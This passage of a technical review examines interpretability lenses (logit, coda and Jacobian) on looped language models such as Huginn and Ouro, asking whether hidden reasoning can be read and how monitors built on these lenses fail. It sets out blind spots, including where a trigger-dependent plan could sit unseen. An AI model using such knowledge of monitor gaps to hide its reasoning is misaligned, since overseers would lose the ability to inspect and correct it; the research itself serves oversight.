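In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues asked whether Huginn's iterations contain a hidden chain of thought. They gave it arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. Huginn was not meant to write out any reasoning, so they used a system message to request only the final answer and included four example questions with only their answers. They ran the model for 16 iterations, half the training average of 32, which produced 68 layer outputs per question.

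For the first 100 questions, Lu and colleagues decoded the state at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the start of its answer. In the notation used earlier for the logit lens, the coda lens is

CodaLens(h) = Norm(Coda(Norm(h))) · W,

where Coda stands for the two closing layers. At each layer output, they recorded how highly each lens ranked the token that Huginn went on to predict.

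The predicted token's rank swung widely in a cycle of four layers. After R4, the logit lens ranked it far down the vocabulary, while the coda lens ranked it near the top. After most of the other layers, the pattern reversed. Lu and colleagues also counted how many of each lens's top five tokens were digits or a minus sign, which can begin a whole number. These tokens made up a large share of the logit lens's top five after R1, R2 and R3, but almost none of it after R4. They made up nearly all of the coda lens's top five after R4, and almost none of it after R1 or R2.

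The table shows the top five words for one question at iteration 16. Some are only fragments of words.

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

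The bottom right entry, "6", is the model's actual prediction, because applying the coda lens to R4's output at the last iteration is exactly how Huginn produces its answer. The logit lens ranked "5" first after R1, R2 and R3, both at that iteration and at iteration 8. An overseer who trusted the logit lens at those layers because it returned digits would have read a digit that didn't match the model's output.

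Neither lens produced digits at iteration 1. The logit lens gave mostly formatting symbols after the first three layers, and words such as "heavier" and "colleges" after R4. The coda lens after R4 gave a minus sign, "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The". The lists were nearly identical for three different questions, so at this stage the top words carried almost no information about the sum.

Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 stands out because its output goes to both the next iteration and the closing layers. During training, the closing layers only ever received R4's output. When the coda lens applies them to a state from R1, it gives them a kind of input they were never trained on, so the "clarification" may reflect the closing layers more than the state.

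*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared Huginn's states with those after 128 iterations. The state after each repeated layer approached its own fixed point, a value that further iterations leave unchanged. Once settled, Huginn therefore keeps cycling through the same four states. A decoder that suits one of them may not suit the next, which may also help explain why the two decoders disagree.

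The exact pattern may also depend on the prompts. When Wang and Reid applied the logit lens to eight chat prompts, the probability it gave to the next token was low throughout the loop but highest after R4, where Lu and colleagues had found that the lens performed worst. So a researcher should check a lens on the kind of text it will be used for, as well as on each layer, as Lu and colleagues recommend.

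### Looking for the intermediate result

A model that computes (2 × 3) + 1 in steps first calculates 6 and then 7. If Huginn works this way across its iterations, "6" should rise towards the top of the decoded words first, and "7" should follow some iterations later.

Lu and colleagues looked for this order in 67 of the roughly 2,000 questions. Huginn had answered all 67 correctly, and in each one the intermediate and final results were different single digits. To avoid the swings between layers, they read only R3 with the logit lens and only R4 with the coda lens. They tracked the ranks of the two results and, for comparison, the rank of the word "the".

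Both results rose quickly in rank in the first few iterations, but the final result ranked above the intermediate one, which was not the expected order. The other repeated layers showed no sign of the expected order either.

Lu and colleagues also report that the two results swapped ranks at around iteration 6 in most examples. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the final result was consistently ahead, unless the lead was small or held only on average. They suggest that the model might be using the intermediate result to re-evaluate its answer, but leave the question open. The ranks could also swap if the model were only moving probability between plausible digits.

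A digit with no role in the sum would have been a better control than the word "the". By iteration 8, the coda lens's top five tokens after R4 were all digits, presumably because the worked examples called for a number. Any digit would then have risen early, whether or not the model had computed it. If the intermediate result rose faster or further than the unrelated digit, that would suggest the model had computed it, even if the final result rose at the same time.

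### More iterations without written reasoning

Lu and colleagues then looked for indirect signs of hidden steps in Huginn's scores. If iterations could replace written reasoning, direct answers to GSM8K problems should improve with more iterations.

| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct answers | 3.11% | 4.47% | 4.78% | 4.93% | 4.70% | 4.93% | 4.62% |

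GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the rise from 3.11% to 4.93% means 24 more correct answers. From 16 iterations on, the scores differ by at most four problems. With written reasoning, Huginn scored 24.87% under strict scoring and 38.13% under more lenient scoring.

The true gap may be wider. Lu and colleagues gave Huginn eight worked examples when they asked for direct answers, but the figures for written reasoning match those Geiping and colleagues published for Huginn without examples. Geiping and colleagues measured 34.80% under strict scoring when they used eight examples and written reasoning.

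Huginn needs more than one iteration even when it can write out its reasoning, since its score falls to zero if it runs only one. The iterations seem to improve each written token without replacing the sequence of tokens. This is fairly good news for an overseer, because on problems of this length Huginn still depends on text that people can read.

### Why no steps appeared

The simplest explanation is that Huginn doesn't work through these sums in steps. It may recall or estimate the answer to a small sum and use further iterations only to refine the estimate. The flat GSM8K scores fit this well. If Huginn could use extra iterations to carry out more steps, it should solve more problems with 64 iterations than with 8, but it solved only three more.

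But the lenses could also have missed some steps. They read only the last token of the prompt, and Huginn could have computed the bracketed part of the sum at an earlier token, then retrieved it through attention. Both steps could also have happened within a single iteration, so readings taken once per iteration would show no delay between them.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested two Ouro models and two ordinary ones and showed that a readout can easily miss a value. Merin compared prompts that differed in a single digit and established that information about the digit was present at the last prompt token. Linear probes given one prompt at a time identified the digit in at most 52% of cases, even after training on 45,000 questions. These probes had to work across varied word problems, which is harder than reading uniform sums. Still, a trained probe can miss a digit copied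 straight from the question, so when an untrained lens doesn't find a computed digit, that is weak evidence that the digit isn't there.

Some evidence suggests that Huginn's states hold information in other forms. Geiping and colleagues found that the states of some tokens, such as the "3" in a maths problem, circle instead of settling. They suggest that these orbits could play a role in arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers. However, Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that Huginn's states encode a signal that distinguishes trajectories leading to correct answers from those leading to wrong ones. This signal could help an overseer judge whether an answer is reliable, but it wouldn't reveal the steps that produced the answer.

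Huginn may be too weak for the test, since it answered only 19% of the arithmetic questions correctly. Lu and colleagues kept only correct answers, but picking a digit at random would be right 10% of the time on single-digit sums. A fair share of the 67 answers could therefore be lucky guesses, with no intermediate result to find. Wang and Reid had a similar problem with a riddle that Huginn got wrong, where the country needed for the answer hardly appeared in the decoded states.

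Merin found that Ouro-1.4B, another looped model, does better than Huginn at answering GSM8K questions without writing out its reasoning. Ouro has fewer than half of Huginn's parameters but far more training, and its score rose from 6.5% with one iteration to 23% with four. Nearly all of the gain came at the second iteration. Ouro also improves at that iteration on tests without arithmetic, so the gain doesn't prove that it computes hidden steps either. But it does show that Huginn's 5% can't be generalized to all looped models.

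Lu and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a hidden chain of thought is limited, and that their tools may have missed a subtler one. That seems right for Huginn, but the result supports no conclusion about a more capable model, which would have more reasoning to hide and might hide it at other tokens or in other forms.

### Corrections and steps

*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (von Busch, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same model. It was a 30-hour research sprint project from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety. Von Busch developed the coda lens independently and found that it gave readable results in the later repeated layers, where the plain logit lens did not.

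In the clearest example, Huginn computed 732 + 359 with 32 iterations per token and correctly answered 1091. For the third digit, the coda lens after R4 showed "0" as the most likely token up to iteration 22 and "9" from iteration 23. With 16 iterations, the model would have written "0" and got the sum wrong. In another example, Huginn had to decide from a list of facts about animals whether a dog called Elf was herbivorous. Over 16 iterations, most of the probability gradually moved to the correct answer, "False".

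These observations are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. Reading one layer with one lens removes the swings between layers and leaves the prediction Huginn would make if it stopped at each iteration. Accuracy depends on the iteration count because this prediction changes. Olszowiec and colleagues likewise found that Huginn's word predictions settle more gradually than those of the other looped models they tested.

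Later iterations do more than make corrections. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) tracked Huginn's choices on 128 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 128 from the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table compares the choice at an early iteration with that at iteration 32.

| Test | Starting iteration | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong option to another | No change |
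|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 67 |
| MMLU | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
| ARC | 4 | 23 | 27 | 51 | 27 |
| ARC | 16 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 99 |

After iteration 4, changes from wrong to right clearly outnumbered changes from right to wrong on MMLU but not on ARC. After iteration 16, they were slightly outnumbered on both. Huginn's final accuracy on ARC was 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of the changes there may be noise. Von Busch's examples are real, but an overseer who sees a decoded answer change late in the loop has little reason to assume that it improved.

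Even a reliable pattern of corrections would not amount to step-by-step reasoning. Gradual refinement repeatedly replaces an estimate of the same quantity, whereas step-by-step reasoning computes a different quantity that a later step needs. For (2 × 3) + 1, refinement might produce 5, then 8, then 7, while step-by-step reasoning would produce 6, then 7.

The "0" in von Busch's example looks like a poor estimate. The third digit of 1091 comes from adding 3, 5 and a carried 1. A model that had added the columns but not yet the carry would show "8", and nothing in that calculation gives "0" for this digit. The "0" could be a repeat of the digit Huginn had just written.

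The coda lens is also biased towards signs of refinement, because at R4 it shows candidates for the next output, and an intermediate result may not be among them. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because an overseer could learn from an intermediate step how the model reached its answer, but would learn little from a draft that isn't in the finished answer.

An intervention could separate the two cases. For (2 × 3) + 1, replacing the intermediate result 6 with a 4 inside the state should change the answer to 5 only if Huginn uses the 6. Neither Lu and colleagues nor von Busch ran this kind of experiment, but both name it as the next step. Wang and Reid have since run causal tests on Huginn, which indicate that it keeps rereading the prompt and recomputing the content of its state instead of storing that content from one iteration to the next.

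## The Jacobian lens: how far a readout reaches across iterations

The logit lens and the coda lens show which word a model is close to producing, so they can easily miss an intermediate result that the model uses but never outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens to find such results. It decodes a state by the effect such a state usually has on later states. Researchers can also use it to edit the decoded content and see whether the model's answer changes.

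Wang and Reid adapted the lens to Ouro and Huginn in September 2026. It returned sensible content from both models, but only over short stretches of the computation. Beyond those stretches, it still returned words, but they were misleading.

### From small changes to words

Suppose a researcher adds a small amount to one number in an early hidden state and lets the model finish its computation. Every number in a later state may shift a little. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the later state's number i per unit of change in the earlier state's number j. As *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) explains, adding a small vector to the earlier state changes the later state by about the Jacobian times that vector.

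The sensitivities differ between prompts, so Gurnee and colleagues average them over many prompts. They also average over pairs of tokens, in which the later state belongs to the same token as the earlier one or to a token after it. With h for the earlier state and h_target for the later one, the lens is

J = mean of ∂h_target / ∂h

JacobianLens(h) = Norm(J h) · W.

Norm and W are the model's own rescaling and output layer, as in the logit lens. The logit lens skips the remaining layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens as replacing those layers with a linear map.

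The earlier toy state was (2, 1, 3), with "red" as (1, 0, 0), "blue" as (0, 1, 0) and "purple" as (1, 1, 0). Suppose the remaining layers flip the sign of the second number and add the third number to the first. J then has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and J h is (5, −1, 3). The scores are 5 for red, −1 for blue and 4 for purple, so the reading is "red". The logit lens returned "purple" and did not use the third number. The Jacobian lens uses it because later layers add it to the first.

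Averaging can undo this advantage. If the later layers add the third number to the first in half the prompts and subtract it in the other half, the average sensitivity is zero. The third number then has no effect on the lens's readout, although it affects the result in every prompt.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians averaged. They show that the lens favours directions with a large effect on later states, provided the effect is similar across later tokens and contexts. Measurements on four open models agreed with this. They also prove that a favoured direction may account for hardly any of the variation in the state. The top words are therefore a selection that may leave out much of the state's content.

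The tuned lens also uses a linear map, but it learns that map by matching the model's final output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, argues that such a map picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including associations that later layers have not yet computed. A Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to trigger that later processing, so it should more closely reflect what the state contains now. Even so, the review predicts that the Jacobian lens will miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

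The same matrix gives each word a direction in the earlier state. With u for the word's vector in the output layer, the direction is

d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and the division sets the length to 1. In the toy model the direction for "blue" is (0, −1, 0), so a researcher who wants to make "blue" more likely must lower the second number. Three edits follow from this:

- Insertion adds a chosen amount of the direction: h + αd.
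- Removal subtracts however much of it the state contains: h − (h · d)d.
- A swap exchanges one word's direction for another's.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes these edits as a main advantage over the logit and tuned lenses, which can do little more than decode.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to an ordinary transformer and found a band of middle layers holding concepts that the model could report and that affected its answers. They compare it to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which many brain processes share a small store of information. Neuronpedia's interactive guide, *jacobian lens*, illustrates the idea with the question of how many legs the web-spinning animal has. A model that answers only "eight" presumably represents "spider" internally first.

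### Treating iterations as layers

The lens needs an earlier and a later point in one sequence of layers, but a looped transformer reuses the same layers, so Wang and Reid unrolled the loop and treated each application of a layer as a separate layer. Unrolled, Ouro-2.6B has 192 layers, and Huginn, with 16 iterations, has 68. For comparison, they used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. They fitted every lens on the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each.

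Some mistakes in this procedure raise no error message. A standard tool for recording hidden states keeps only those from the last iteration, because each iteration overwrites the one before. Huginn's code runs some iterations without tracking gradients, and if a researcher passes it a single iteration count, it runs every iteration that way, so every Jacobian through the loop is exactly zero. Wang and Reid added tests for both mistakes.

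The choice of target for the lens mattered more. In an ordinary transformer the natural target is the final state, and Wang and Reid first used it for the looped models too, but it failed on both. They then fitted separate lenses aimed at the ends of individual iterations.

### The country shaped like a boot

One test prompt was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". To answer, a model has to work out that the country is Italy, a word the prompt doesn't contain.

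A lens aimed at the end of each iteration showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in Ouro's middle layers during the first iteration, then "Italy" from the second through the fourth. The lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation during the first three iterations. An overseer using only the final-output lens would have concluded that Ouro did nothing recognisable until the last iteration, although it had identified the country two iterations earlier.

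Harder questions took more iterations than easier ones. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top word by the end of the first iteration. For 47 + 38, the readout at the loop end showed "eighty" from the second iteration, but the answer didn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth. Wang and Reid suggest that a partial answer forms early. That may be right, but "eighty" is also the start of the written-out answer, "eighty-five".

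A related riddle asked for the boot-shaped country's currency before 2002, and Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". Wang and Reid counted how often each concept appeared across layers and tokens. "Euro", which Ouro never said, peaked at 259 appearances in the second iteration and then fell to 188. "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four iterations. The lens showed a plausible wrong answer becoming less frequent while the concept behind the right one became more frequent, which is the kind of information an overseer would want.

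Another example shows why the lens's top word calls for caution. Wang and Reid asked the models to think of a sport and describe the atmosphere at a match without naming it. In one of Ouro's third-iteration states, the lens gave "football" a probability of 50%, "soccer" 21% and "rugby" 7%. The readout correctly showed that Ouro was working with sports, but Ouro later settled on rugby.

### Why the content doesn't cross Ouro's loop ends

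The final lens might have failed because it had to bridge too many layers. Jacobians from different prompts agree over short distances but diverge over long ones, so their average shrinks towards zero. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the lens's error on the ordinary model Qwen3-8B grows with the distance between the earlier layer and the target.

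To separate the effect of distance from the effect of looping, Wang and Reid took states that contained "Italy", mapped them to a later layer that also contained it, and checked whether the mapped states still contained the concept. The match column gives the cosine similarity between the mapped state and the real later state, where 1 means they have the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

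| Mapping | Layers crossed | Match | "Italy" survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle layers to the end of the same iteration | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of iteration 2 to middle of iteration 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

Qwen's mapping preserved "Italy" across 39 layers, even though it matched the real state poorly overall. The mapping across the end of Ouro's loop matched better but lost the concept. "Italy" fell to about a tenth of its strength in the real state, no better than unrelated concepts, while the state as a whole kept 27% to 46% of its size. So distance alone can't explain the loss, at least for this riddle.

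Wang and Reid begin their explanation with Ouro's training, which scored a word prediction at the end of every iteration. Each iteration therefore has to turn its results into a form the output layer can read. The next iteration then converts this word-like state back into the form its middle layers use. This conversion is nonlinear and depends on the prompt, so no single average matrix can reproduce it.

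The loop ends themselves are very readable. Wang and Reid applied the logit lens to them on Wikipedia text and measured the KL divergence from the model's final prediction in nats, the natural-logarithm unit. It was 1.7 nats after the first of four iterations, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. If the final prediction gave one word 100% probability, a reading that gave it 18% would be 1.7 nats away, and one that gave it 90% would be 0.1 nats away. The top word matched the final one for about 60% of tokens after the first iteration and 92% after the third.

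This readability drops quickly on either side of a loop end. One layer before the end of the fourth iteration, agreement was 71% and the divergence was 0.8 nats. In the middle of an iteration, the logit lens matched the token Ouro went on to write at 1–7% of positions. An overseer can therefore read Ouro's current prediction at a loop end with no special tools, but needs a lens fitted to that iteration to see the concepts behind the prediction.

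Iterations can represent content in similar ways despite the break at the loop end. Lenses that start the same number of layers before their own loop ends were similar across Ouro's iterations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.885. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly found that linear probes trained to detect correct answers in the second or third iteration of a further-trained Ouro worked on the fourth without measurable loss. A decoder fitted to one iteration can thus work on another, even though a linear map from one to the other loses the content.

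The evidence that the word-like loop ends cause the loss is weaker. Wang and Reid point to Huginn, whose training scored no intermediate predictions and whose concepts stay readable through all 16 iterations. But Huginn also receives the prompt again at every iteration. That alone could keep a concept readable, and their experiments suggest that it does.

### Huginn's reach of about two iterations

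Wang and Reid used four lenses with different targets to read a single run of Huginn on the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". The table shows where each lens ranked "Tokyo" first.

| Lens target | Iterations where "Tokyo" ranked first |
|---|---|
| End of iteration 4 | 2–3 |
| End of iteration 8 | 7 |
| End of iteration 12 | 10–11 |
| Final output | 14–15 |

Each lens worked only in the one or two iterations before its target. With the final lens alone, Huginn would seem to find the answer at iteration 14, about twelve iterations later than it actually does. Two of Huginn's iterations contain only eight layers, whereas the lens spanned 39 in Qwen, so a lens's reach on one model is weak evidence of its reach on another.

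Harder questions again took more iterations. When the model was asked for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "French" appeared in the lens readout by iteration 3. For a question about the boot-shaped country, the relevant concepts appeared only late and weakly. "French" could be an intermediate result of the kind that Lu and colleagues failed to find in Huginn's arithmetic, but it could also be the start of "French franc".

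If "Tokyo" is readable at iterations 3, 7, 11 and 15, Huginn could be storing the answer or recomputing it each time. Wang and Reid tested this by interfering with the encoded prompt, e, while leaving the state alone. A stored answer should survive this, at least late in the run.

First they weakened e. At 75% of its normal strength, Huginn still produced its usual next token on seven or eight of eight prompts. At 25% or less, it did so on none of them, even when they weakened e only for the last four of the 16 iterations. When they removed e completely from iteration 8, the median rank of the answer fell from 11 at iteration 7 to 2,749 at iteration 8 and then to about 40,000, no better than chance.

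Removing e gives the repeated block an input unlike any in its training, so the collapse could reflect a broken computation instead of a missing memory. Wang and Reid avoided this problem by replacing e partway through the run with the encoding of a prompt that differed in one word. They swapped three pairs of prompts in both directions, starting at several different iterations. Huginn's output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 swaps, including those that began at iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to the top within about four.

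Huginn therefore seems to keep its content for only about two iterations unless the prompt renews it. Olszowiec and colleagues found independent support for this in noise tests, where re-read loops recovered from damage to their state but carry loops lost the prompt. An overseer who decodes a concept from Huginn's state at iteration 5 can't assume that the model still relies on it at iteration 15, because by then the model has worked the content out again from the prompt.

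### Concepts that only seemed to accumulate

The short reach also made Huginn falsely appear to gather more and more concepts as it computed. Wang and Reid asked the models what the largest land animal eats and counted the words that the lens returned at every layer and token. With the original four lenses, Huginn's count rose steadily over the iterations.

The rise came from the spacing of the lenses. A lens returns more content near its target, and the later states were closer to their lens's target than the earlier ones. When Wang and Reid fitted twelve more lenses, so that every state was within one iteration of a target, the upward trend disappeared. The total count rose from 638 to 1,622, and the number of layers with no content fell from 32 to zero.

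A second counting method, from Gurnee and colleagues, gave the same flat profile. It rebuilds each state from a small number of word directions and counts only those that contribute substantially. The count was 5 concepts in the first stretch of one iteration, 31 to 44 in each of eleven consecutive stretches in the middle, and 92 in the closing layers. But the two methods often gave different words for the same state, and some smaller findings held under only one of them, so a concept count is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

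### Editing what the lens shows

The readings of "Italy" and "Tokyo" show only that a decoder can find these concepts. For this reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the logit lens to small looped transformers, pairs such readings with interventions. Wang and Reid ran all eleven kinds of behavioural test from Gurnee and colleagues' study on the three models. The table gives the results of the main edits.

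| Result of the edit | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for a word the model was about to say enters its top five | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Inserted unrelated concept becomes the top word when the model is asked what it is thinking of | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| Swapping an intermediate concept changes the answer to match | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Correct answer survives removal of the concept the question depends on | 72% | 71% | 61% |
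| Correct answer survives removal of an unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Huginn's 98% comes from 124 of 126 trials in which Wang and Reid replaced a concept that Huginn had already computed and was about to output. When they inserted 97 concepts that Huginn wasn't computing, it output none of them, and none reached even the top hundred words at any strength. The insertions did improve the concepts' median rank, from 40,666 to 16,258. An overseer therefore can't check a lens on Huginn by inserting a concept and asking the model about it.

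Wang and Reid link Ouro's success on this test to its training, which scored every iteration. Because Ouro is the only one of the three models trained this way, many other differences between them could also explain the result.

The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that Huginn reasons with the content the lens shows. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that in some of the original experiments, the edit may only make the model more likely to say a particular word. The same explanation fits a test in which the edited concept is also the expected output.

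Swapping an intermediate concept is a better test, because the answer should change to a word that the researcher never inserted. For example, replacing Italy with France in a question about a capital should turn "Rome" into "Paris". But the edit could still favour "Paris" directly if the directions for France and Paris overlap. The review found signs of this on Qwen3.6-27B, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Ouro's results are also consistent with this. With edits in all the later iterations, 33 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries, 24 for animals, 16 for months and none for numbers.

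The effect of a swap depended on which iterations were edited. On Ouro, Wang and Reid changed 38% of answers by swapping the concept in iterations 2, 3 and 4, but only 21% by swapping it in iteration 2 alone. In the failed trials, the new answer's median rank was 7 at the end of iteration 2 but fell to 44 by iteration 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Swapping only in iteration 4 changed just 25% of answers, apparently because the original answer was already too well established.

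On Huginn, editing only the last stretch before the output succeeded 25 times out of 192, the same as editing all three tested stretches. Editing only the second-to-last stretch succeeded just 5 times. Huginn's low scores partly reflect its limited ability, because it answered only 44% of the unedited questions correctly.

Ouro used the content of its second iteration, but later iterations could restore a single concept removed from it. When Wang and Reid removed one direction from that iteration, all 42 correct answers survived. When they removed the ten directions that best described each state, only 6 survived. As a control, they removed ten random word directions from all the later iterations, and 37 answers survived. Ouro doesn't receive the prompt again, so the later iterations must have restored the missing concept from the rest of its hidden states.

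### What a monitor has to check

Before developers can rely on an automated monitor built on the Jacobian lens, they need to know how far the lens reaches. They can measure this with questions whose intermediate concept they know, by moving the lens away from its target until the concept disappears. They have to repeat the measurement for each model, but fitting enough lenses need not take much computation. On Huginn, lenses for different iterations were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991) when they started the same distance before their targets, so one iteration's lens can serve for all the others. According to the review, Gurnee and colleagues also got nearly as good a lens from ten prompts as from a thousand.

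Lens readouts from different iterations or different models are comparable only if they are equally far from the target. Otherwise a monitor could report that a harmful concept is growing stronger when the readouts are only getting closer to the target, as with Huginn's apparent accumulation.

Developers also need to know what rank a word would reach by chance. In a vocabulary of 65,536 words, an unrelated word has an average rank of about 32,768. But a monitor that scans many states and keeps the best rank will often find a much better one. With 64 independent readings, the best rank of an unrelated word would average about 65,537 / 65, or roughly 1,000. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the true figure depends on the model. Developers can estimate it by running the same scan for unrelated words.

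Overall agreement with the model's output is a poor substitute for this baseline. Across the 39 layers of Qwen where the lens preserved "Italy", its top word matched the model's final word only 2% of the time, so a developer who judged lenses by agreement would have discarded this lens.

Finally, to show that the model uses some content, a researcher has to edit that content and make a matched edit to unrelated content as a control. The edit has to fall within the lens's reach and, on a model like Ouro, cover all the remaining iterations. An edit can also fail because it is too strong. When Wang and Reid doubled the strength of their swaps, the successes on Ouro fell from 73 of 192 to 14. If an edit has no effect, the researcher should try a wider one before concluding that the model doesn't use the content.

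A lens that passes all these checks can still miss content that the model isn't using yet. When Wang and Reid asked the models to remember lists of words, the lens could retrieve only 2.4 words from Ouro, 1.8 from Huginn and 0.7 from Qwen, compared with about 25 in the original study. The largest model had the lowest score, and the method that rebuilds states from word directions roughly doubled all three scores, so they probably reflect the lens's limits more than the models' memory.

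Wang and Reid conclude that the lens can't detect any content that isn't driving the next token. That seems too strong, because J is a fixed average over other prompts and doesn't change when a concept has no effect on the next token in the current one. The lens would miss such a concept if the model stored it in directions that seldom affect the output, or that affect it differently in each context. A plan that depends on a later trigger might be stored this way, so an overseer could miss it. The lens also shows only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes most plans.

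These results rest on few prompts and small models. Only one riddle, with the concept "Italy", was used to test whether a concept survives Ouro's loop end, and the prompt-weakening test used eight prompts. Ouro-2.6B and Huginn also differ in size, training data, intermediate scoring and whether they re-read the prompt, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Wang and Reid propose training models that differ only in what happens between iterations.

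Repeating the whole study on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking changed the main results by only a few points. The success rate of swaps in all the later iterations fell from 38% to 35%. The review's conclusions are less certain for models trained much more heavily in hidden reasoning, because their states may drift away from directions that correspond to words.

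## Eight looped models followed iteration by iteration

Wang and Reid compared only two looped models, whereas Olszowiec and colleagues took the same measurements on eight: LoopUS, Parcae, Rec-OLMo, Huginn and four versions of Ouro. They read each model through its own output path at the end of every loop, so the readings show how its prediction of the next word develops.

The prompts came in five sets of up to 300: competition problems from the MATH collection, school problems from GSM8K, short sums, a mix of harmful and harmless requests, and questions about a short passage. Each model first wrote its answer, always choosing the highest-scoring word. Olszowiec and colleagues then passed the finished text through the model again and recorded every iteration at every token.

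### When the top word stops changing

The decision iteration of a token is the first iteration from which its top word stays the same until the end of the loop. With a_t for the top word after iteration t, and T for the last iteration,

decision iteration = the smallest t for which a_t = a_(t+1) = … = a_T.

Suppose the top word over six iterations is "Lyon", "Paris", "Lyon", "Paris", "Paris", "Paris". The decision iteration is 4, although "Paris" first led at iteration 2. If the loop had ended after three iterations, the decision iteration would have been 3 and the final top word would have been "Lyon". The measure depends on where the run ends, so it can't be calculated before then. It also doesn't show whether "Paris" is correct.

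The table gives the percentage of answer tokens whose top word was already final at iteration 1. The average covers the first four prompt sets.

| Model | Iterations run | Average | MATH | Harmful and harmless requests | Iteration by which 90% were final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 80% | 82% | 70% | 2–5 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 76% | 83% | 61% | 2–4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 89% | 89% | 83% | 1–2 |
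| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 85% | 90% | 73% | 2–3 |
| Parcae | 8 | 88% | 90% | 85% | 2–3 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | 88% | 83% | 1–2 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 33% | 34% | 32% | 2 |
| Huginn | 16 | 33% | 42% | 31% | 8–11 |

In six of the eight models, the top word after one iteration was usually the final one. LoopUS needed two iterations, after which 96% of its top words were final. Only Huginn's predictions developed gradually.

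The rates are high partly because they were measured on the models' own answers. Each answer consists of words the model ranked first, so it is easier for that model to predict than text from another source. On the prompts, the Ouro models' top word was already final at iteration 1 for only 63–66% of tokens, close to the roughly 60% that Wang and Reid found on Wikipedia text. Parcae and Rec-OLMo were not trained to follow instructions and often repeat themselves, which makes their output especially predictable.

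An early decision doesn't mean one iteration would have been enough. Ouro generated the text in these measurements using six iterations, whereas a model limited to one would have to continue from its own mistakes. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking on MATH, later iterations changed the top word for 17% of tokens, or 34 in a 200-token solution. Even one wrong digit can spoil a solution. Zhu and colleagues also found that this model solved hardly any OlympiadBench problems with one iteration.

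### How late the exit gate fires

Ouro's exit gate seems very slow by comparison. Olszowiec and colleagues counted the gate as firing at the first iteration from which its output stayed above 0.5. On average, the decision iteration of the four Ouro models was between 1.4 and 1.8, and the gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 iterations later, between 4.7 and 5.9. In LoopUS, the gap was 16.6 iterations out of 20.

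For Ouro, these gaps exaggerate the delay in normal use. The model normally runs at most four iterations, and its gate wasn't trained on a fifth or sixth. A token can also stop without a gate output above 0.5, because the stopping rule adds up the probabilities from all iterations so far.

The gate also learned to predict whether another iteration would reduce the prediction error. That error can fall while the top word stays the same, for example when the probability of the correct word rises from 60% to 90%. An overseer therefore can't assume that the model first reached its top word at the iteration where it exited.

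### Which iteration predicts the prompt best

Olszowiec and colleagues also tested whether predictions from later iterations are more accurate. They used the prompt tokens because the text itself supplies the correct next token there. The test therefore measures how well an iteration predicts text the model didn't write, rather than how well the model solves the problem in that text.

The table gives averages over the five prompt sets. The last two columns compare the first iteration with the last.

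| Model | Accuracy at iteration 1 | Best accuracy | Accuracy at last iteration | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4% | 60.5% | 58.0% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
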